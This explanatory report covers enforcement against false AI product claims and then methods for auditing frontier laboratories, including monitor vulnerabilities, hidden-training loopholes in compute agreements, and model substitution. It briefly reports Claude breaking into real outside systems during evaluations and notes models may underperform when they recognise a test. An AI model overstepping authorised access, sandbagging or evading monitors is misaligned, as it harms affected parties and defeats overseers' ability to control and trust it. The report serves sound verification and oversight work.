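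Other prosecutions of AI companies' founders concern customers and revenue. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI for training and education. They allege that at least 90% of the $421 million in revenue the company reported for 2023 was fake, and that it sent investors' money to sham customers, who sent it back disguised as sales revenue. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the charged conduct did not concern AI. In 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged the founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, alleging that she invented customers and forged bank statements. Contacting the supposed customers might have exposed the alleged fraud in either case, but testing the software would not have.

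### False claims to customers

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and hired no lawyers to check its work. An FTC order made final in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

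Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on a public website. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from their results on academic text, but its customers mainly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

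The FTC's April 2025 announcement mistakenly gave the tool's accuracy as 53% and compared it to a coin toss. The tool recognised 53.2% of the AI-written passages, but its overall accuracy was 74.5%. If half the test passages were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the tool must have recognised about 96% of the human-written passages, whereas a coin toss would have mislabelled half of them. The tool was still much worse than advertised, especially for a customer who wanted to know whether readers would spot AI-written copy.

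Air AI sold what it called conversational AI and said it could replace customer service staff, according to CFO Dive. The FTC sued in August 2025, and a March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment. The company and its owners have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. The FTC's main allegations were about promised earnings and refunds, so the case is weak evidence about whether the software worked.

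Cox Media Group sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI and conversations picked up by smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists from data brokers, resold at a markup. Cox bought the service from a smaller firm, MindSift, and resold it under its own name, according to the FTC's complaint against MindSift. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and MindSift and another firm $25,000 each, in settlements that became final in August, according to The Desk (2026).

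States have brought similar cases. One involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is a false or invented output. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have had to ask how "critical" differs from "severe", and whether Pieces was counting notes, sentences or facts. By the rule of three, a tester would need to check about 300,000 items without finding an error to support either rate.

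Texas called the rates Pieces advertised "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. For five years, whenever it advertises a metric, it must define the metric and explain the calculation, according to Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

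### Evidence before the claim

US advertising law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC could therefore bring a case over DoNotPay's missing tests without showing that its chatbot gave bad legal advice. A good test result obtained after the advertisement appears does not cure the violation. In Cen and Alur's terms, the law presumes that the claim is unsupported and requires the seller to rebut that presumption.

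Regulators have not settled what counts as enough evidence for an AI product. Crowell expects it to include information about how a model was trained and tested (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The FTC's order against Workado requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" (*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). Workado's evidence failed on quality because the company relied only on the students' results for academic text. Timeliness should matter even more for products whose models change every few months, since a test of last year's version is poor support for a claim about this year's.

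Workado must also keep its evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The order includes no payment, but each violation can cost up to $53,088. A buyer can similarly ask every seller for the test behind each advertised number, including its date, product version and sample size. If a seller takes three weeks to provide the test, it probably did not have it when it wrote the advertisement.

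### How the cases began

Agencies rarely explain what prompted an investigation, but in several cases someone had questioned the company publicly or privately long before.

| Company | Earlier sign of trouble | Authorities acted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joonko | A suspicious investor asked for bank statements, April 2023 or earlier | June 2024 | At least 14 months |
| iLearningEngines | A research firm accused it of inventing customers, August 2024 | April 2026 | 20 months |
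| Cox Media Group | Its sales presentation became public, September 2024 or earlier | May 2026 | At least 20 months |
| Nate | The Information reported that people placed its orders, June 2022 | April 2025 | 34 months |

Hindenburg Research, which accused iLearningEngines, was a short seller, meaning it profited if the share price fell. Short sellers have reason both to investigate thoroughly and to exaggerate, so their reports are best treated as leads. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about Cox's presentation in 2024, suspected at the time that "active listening" was just a fancy name for ordinary ad targeting.

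Insiders are harder to count because the SEC protects the identity of whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with penalties above $1 million. Delphia's and Global Predictions' penalties were far below that, and Presto paid no fine, so an employee who reported claims like theirs could expect no reward.

The public documents don't show that an independent technical test started any of these cases. Workado comes closest, because the FTC used the students' published results. The record is therefore probably skewed towards claims that leave written evidence, such as forged invoices, messages and sales slides. A relay that secretly serves a cheaper model leaves much less evidence, and none of these cases is about model substitution.

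### Objections to the enforcement record

One complaint is that cases come too late. By the time prosecutors charged anyone, Nate had closed, and Joonko and iLearningEngines were bankrupt. Investigators need time to prove intent, and Cox's customers should get some money back, but a buyer who relies on regulators will usually learn about a false claim after paying for it.

Another limitation is that many companies settle. Delphia, Global Predictions, DoNotPay and Presto all settled without admitting anything, so no court has tested the evidence against them. Quinn Emanuel argues that this leaves the limits of liability unclear, at least until the case against Nate's founder reaches a verdict. But the legal theory is older than these cases. In 2022, juries convicted the founders of the blood-testing company Theranos and the truck maker Nikola of fraud for misleading investors about their technology,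 though Nikola's founder later received a pardon.

Discouraging honest statements is a more serious risk. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". A cautious company might stop advertising its automation rate and just call its product "AI-powered", which would leave buyers with less to check. Velikodny wants the SEC to treat every unsupported AI claim as important to investors by definition, which could make companies even more cautious. The Texas settlement seems a better model, because Pieces can keep publishing its error rates if it explains them.

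### State attorneys general and the FTC's 2026 proposal

State attorneys general mostly use consumer protection laws that predate modern AI. According to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), they are focusing particularly on products sold as replacements for licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general set up an AI unit in November 2026.

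In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving customers who expect accurate ones. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Under the proposal, ordinary errors would not break the law, but overstating a system's accuracy could, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

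The FTC's AI policy proposal has drawn strong criticism. Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC identifies no deceived consumers and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. All but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026).

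These objections do not apply to the cases about backends. The FTC needed only facts about what Cox's service did to decide whether Cox listened to conversations, but it would have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like before it could decide whether a company has distorted a chatbot's answers about politics. Buyers also want to know about hidden instructions that change a model's answers, but they can find out more simply by asking for the instructions.

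### What to put in the contract

Many contracts have a clause that makes only the written agreement binding, which can cancel a salesperson's promises, so the buyer should attach the seller's signed statement about automation, accuracy and models to the contract. Other contract terms can give the buyer some of the evidence a subpoena would provide.

| Term | What the seller agrees to | Loophole to close |
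|---|---|---|
| Defined metrics | Each figure, with its denominator and product version | Figures "for information only" |
| Log access | The raw row for every task, in a form the buyer can copy | Summaries, or logs that the seller deletes after 30 days |
| Audit rights | Site visits, staff interviews and unannounced tests from anonymous accounts | Rights that stop at the seller and do not reach its suppliers |
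| Notice of changes | A warning before any change of model, precision, settings, standing instructions or supplier | Notice only when the model's name changes |
| Human labour | Who employs the people, where they work, what they can see, and whether they act before the customer gets the result | "We may use human review to improve quality" |
| Refunds | Money back if a check fails | Credit against future invoices only |

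Audit rights need to cover suppliers because the seller may not know what its suppliers do, as with Presto and Hi Auto. If a supplier won't allow an audit, the contract should say so, and the buyer can treat that part of the product as unverified.

The notice term should allow for emergencies. For example, it could require 30 days' warning of planned changes but let the seller fix a security flaw immediately and report the fix within a day. The term has to cover settings as well as models, because a product can get worse while its models keep the same names, as Claude Code did in 2026.

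Access to the log makes larger samples practical. Suppose the seller promises a 95% automation rate, and every quarter the buyer draws 300 tasks at random from the log. The seller fails if people worked on 23 or more of them. A seller whose true rate is 95% will fail about 3% of the time, and one whose true rate is 90% will fail about 93% of the time. The 60 test orders described earlier would catch the second seller only 39% of the time. The contract should state the sample size and threshold to prevent disputes after a bad result. The buyer should still place some anonymous orders to check that the log is truthful.

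A refund also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a reseller saves $1,500 a month by sending requests to a cheaper model, and a quarterly check has a 50% chance of catching it. If the reseller only has to return the $4,500 it saved that quarter when caught, it still keeps $2,250 on average. The refund would have to exceed $9,000 for the reseller to lose money on average. Courts in the US and England can refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the buyer's loss, so a refund of all fees since the last passed check is easier to defend than an arbitrary penalty. The buyer can argue that it cannot know which answers in that period were genuine.

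A small customer of a large provider can't negotiate any of this, but it can compare providers' published terms, check that the terms do not forbid testing, pay by the month and keep a second supplier ready.

### What certificates confirm

Sellers often answer questions about their backend with a certificate. The most common in the US is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add other topics. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months.

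The topic closest to an AI claim is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Companies often leave it out. Even when they include it, the auditor works from the company's own description of its system and does not measure how much of the work is automated or identify the model. The report can also exclude suppliers, such as a call centre or a model host. The system description is still worth reading because it normally names the types of service that outside firms provide, and an unexpected staffing contractor is a good reason to ask questions.

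ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside body checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the risks of its AI and follows its own procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, and apply only to the parts of the company they list. The body does not test whether a product works as advertised. ISO/IEC 27001 works similarly for information security.

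These documents are useful for what they cover. A hospital, for example, should want to know that a supplier protects patient records. But a company could hold all these documents while people do most of the work it advertises as automated.

A buyer who wants an accountant to check a specific claim can pay for a separate agreed-upon procedures engagement. The buyer and the seller list the checks, such as drawing 300 rows from the log, matching them to staff accounts and comparing the hours with the contractors' invoices. The accountant does the checks and reports the results without an overall opinion, so the buyer has to decide what the findings mean.

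## Applying these checks to frontier systems

A buyer who suspects a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the model's maker. This doesn't work for checking the maker, because frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, hold the only copies of their closed models. Some of those models are never released outside the company.

### Four claims and the checks that still work

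| Claim | What still works | What fails without an outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale is the one the laboratory safety-tested | Hashes of the tested weights, attestation, and the same questions before and after release | Comparison with a copy the tester controls |
| The stated safeguards are on | Planted cases from ordinary accounts | Little, if the safeguard changes the answer; tests can't reveal silent monitoring |
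| Staff use internal models as described | Logs, interviews and planted cases | Every outside test, because there is no public endpoint |
| A training run stayed under a limit | Computing records and repeated stretches of training | Estimates based on the model's answers |

An evaluator who tests a closed model before release can save its answers to a set of obscure questions as a reference, as Fang and colleagues do, and ask the public endpoint the same questions on launch day. If the API returns log probabilities, the method of Chauvin and colleagues might detect even a single step of extra training. But a laboratory that fixes a flaw after testing also changes the weights, so a mismatch is a reason to ask what changed and doesn't show that the model became less safe.

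### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In small print, Meta attributed the score to an unreleased "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick noticed that the leaderboard model wrote longer, chattier answers than the released one, with far more emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

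Maverick's leaderboard score was real, but developers who chose the model because of it got a different model from the one that earned it. Outsiders could establish this because Meta had published the weights. Leaderboard operators can avoid the problem with open models by running the published weights themselves, but with closed models they have to call the maker's endpoint and trust that customers reach the same model.

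A model can also behave differently in a safety test than in a product, even when the weights are identical. OpenAI points out in its advice on outside evaluations that the software around a model, which determines its tools, memory and number of attempts, can greatly change its performance. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), cybersecurity evaluations also normally run without the safeguards that ship with released models. That makes sense for finding out what a model could do once someone gets past the safeguards, but the result doesn't show what customers can do with the product. For each result, a safety report should therefore give the instructions, tools and safeguards used, along with a hash of the weights.

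### Safeguards and internal models

An auditor doesn't need the laboratory's help to check a safeguard that blocks requests. If the auditor sends 300 requests that the safeguard should block, using ordinary accounts, and it blocks them all, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar requests. This estimate doesn't cover the different requests an attacker would write. Laboratories may also relax safeguards for approved customers, so the auditor needs several types of account.

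When monitoring flags conversations afterwards, the auditor sees no response during the test. The auditor can plant a few suspicious conversations, ask for every alert from that week, and only then reveal which accounts were its own.

Internal models are harder to check because only the laboratory's staff and agents use them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before 21 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

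A laboratory can also miss incidents when it searches its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

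Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the wider search was thorough. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Planting 50 fake incidents in the logs would give a much better estimate of the share the search catches.

### Why outsiders can't measure a training run

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic had made a similar correction in 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

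Outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong because the usual formula, six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, needs two numbers that laboratories keep secret. Suppose an analyst guesses that a model has 1 trillion weights and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it really has 400 billion weights and trained on 25 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵, and the analyst would have wrongly placed it above a limit of 10²⁶. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results.

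Estimating how many chips a laboratory uses is easier, but still imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that one choice about whose computing to count could change its estimates for some developers by 10% to 25%. A laboratory's total also doesn't show how much computing went into any one model.

Outsiders can't check Kaplan's figures either. There is no evidence that they are wrong, but a laboratory can have reasons to prefer a low number. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

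### What auditors could see in late 2026

The laboratories began giving some outsiders access to their internal models in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable ones, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR's reviewers have tended to agree with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in the February 2026 report's section on AI automating research was inadequate, and that based on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

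Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

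Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement that gives METR staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI behaviour. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable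 to an employee's.

| Work | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR's team of six at Anthropic | Employee-like | No veto, but can require certain redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected evaluations and a handful of models | Approves staff and extra access, can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |
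| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with scoped access | Sets the scope, but Apollo may explain the limits publicly |

Transluce can't publish findings on internal-only models, but it will give its full report to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. Transluce will also state which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much to trust a finding of no problems.

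Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations and internal use, but the scope of its work was already in dispute by early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, a reassuring finding would not cover most of what Apollo had planned to examine.

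Access to employees matters as well as access to models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Internal messages were among the best evidence in the Presto and Nate cases. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

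### How much assurance this gives

The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues help to compare these arrangements. Transluce's six weeks with selected material is close to the lowest level, which can find honest mistakes. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was nearer the second level. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. The higher levels require continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. A permanent team with employee-like access is a step towards that, provided the company can't choose what the team sees.

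METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had affected its evidence, which is a useful safeguard, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR could only report that the check had been dropped, whereas the European Commission could demand the records.

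Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too socially close to Anthropic, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. These concerns are fair, although METR's published criticism suggests that these pressures haven't silenced it. The threat to access is harder to answer, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future invitations by criticising redactions. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would remove much of that pressure.

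### When a laboratory has reason to look weaker

Presto and Nate gained by making their software look more capable than it was. A frontier laboratory may gain from this too, as Meta did on the leaderboard. But when an ability would trigger stricter safeguards, regulation or a slowdown, the laboratory has a reason to understate it.

In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but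 it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

A failed order counts against the claim that a shopping app can place orders, but a failed cyberattack supports a laboratory's claim that its model can't carry one out. The laboratory's staff therefore have little reason to try hard to make the attack succeed. Fifty failures in a row suggest a success rate below 6%, but only with the tools, instructions and time the tester used. A model might also perform worse when it recognises a test. Evaluators therefore need to choose the tools themselves, read the model's reasoning, and be able to train the model further on the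 task to see whether it improves.

An auditor can also compare what the laboratory tells different audiences. If an investor presentation describes agents that do most of the engineering, but a safety report from the same month calls their contribution modest, the auditor should ask for the usage logs behind both claims.

### Checking an agreement to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to pace frontier AI development and described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any such commitment, but those evaluators would need something to measure.

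A limit could apply to the computing used in a training run or to the model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. An auditor could check the loss by running the model on text the laboratory has never seen, with an attested hash to identify the weights. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable without its loss changing.

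The remaining option is to limit the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Each company would log each job's chip type, time used, owner or account, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, work on capabilities takes 66% of computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

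An auditor of such a scheme would have to establish at the data centre:

1. how many chips there are, so that the logged hours can be compared with the hours available
2. what software each machine ran, which attestation can show
3. whether the jobs were what the log says, which reruns can show for a random sample

If 5% of the logged hours are falsely labeled, checking 59 random hours gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided each check is reliable. Sampling can't reveal jobs that nobody logged, so the auditor also needs the chip count.

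The model-substitution tests could also help an auditor detect hidden training. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that should only serve customers, and the auditor measures that each can produce 2,000 tokens a second. Together they could produce about 1.73 trillion tokens a day. If the logs for a day contain 1.3 trillion, about a quarter of the capacity is unexplained. The chips may have been idle overnight, or they may have been training a model. A laboratory could hide the gap by answering customers with a smaller model and logging the larger one's name. Reruns such as those of Karvonen and colleagues could detect that substitution.

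Prototypes exist for several of these pieces, including attested GPUs, reruns and FlashProve's proofs. But the experiments covered single machines or single answers, and most involved running models rather than training them.

### Objections and replies

Job logs would reveal unreleased models, research plans and customers' data. A laboratory can reduce this problem by publishing only the totals and giving the details to an auditor. It can also publish hashes of its records in advance, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents. But some customers' contracts forbid the laboratory to keep their conversations, so the auditor can't check those answers by rerunning them. A laboratory could disguise its own research as this kind of traffic, so the auditor would need to confirm that the accounts belong to real, paying customers.

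Asad and Grunseid found that attested GPUs lost 10% to 13% of their speed in training. On 100,000 chips, a 10% loss is equivalent to switching off 10,000. That is a large loss for an ordinary audit, but a company that cuts capabilities work from 66% of its computing to 20% has already accepted a much larger one. Rerunning a few hundred samples takes very little computing.

In a hidden facility, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days, at 400 trillion operations a second per chip. That is only 0.2% of the roughly 16 million comparable chips that Epoch AI estimated were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The run would draw around 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company, and records of chip sales and cloud rentals could also help to locate it.

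If some frontier models need only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as Kaplan's figures suggest, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough to train one, and training runs would be easier to hide than many had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Another forum user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a limit based on the size of a training run would have to be lowered regularly as training methods improve.

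Hiding work in someone else's data centre may be easier than building a secret one. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most, along with research that a company labels as something else. They recommend that companies deny doing either in documents that carry legal liability. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even against a company that tries to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing, a company with 100,000 chips could hide enough to complete a 10²⁶ run in about 16 months, and one with a million chips could do it in seven weeks.

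Someone with physical access to the hardware can defeat current attestation, so a government that suspects a rival would not accept a signature from machines the rival controls. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, so either laboratory would need a cloud company's help to tamper with the chips. This helps only a little, because some of those cloud companies also invest in the laboratories. Until the hardware improves, inspectors would have to compare evidence from different people, such as power bills, chip deliveries, job logs and staff interviews, because anyone cheating would need to falsify all of it consistently.
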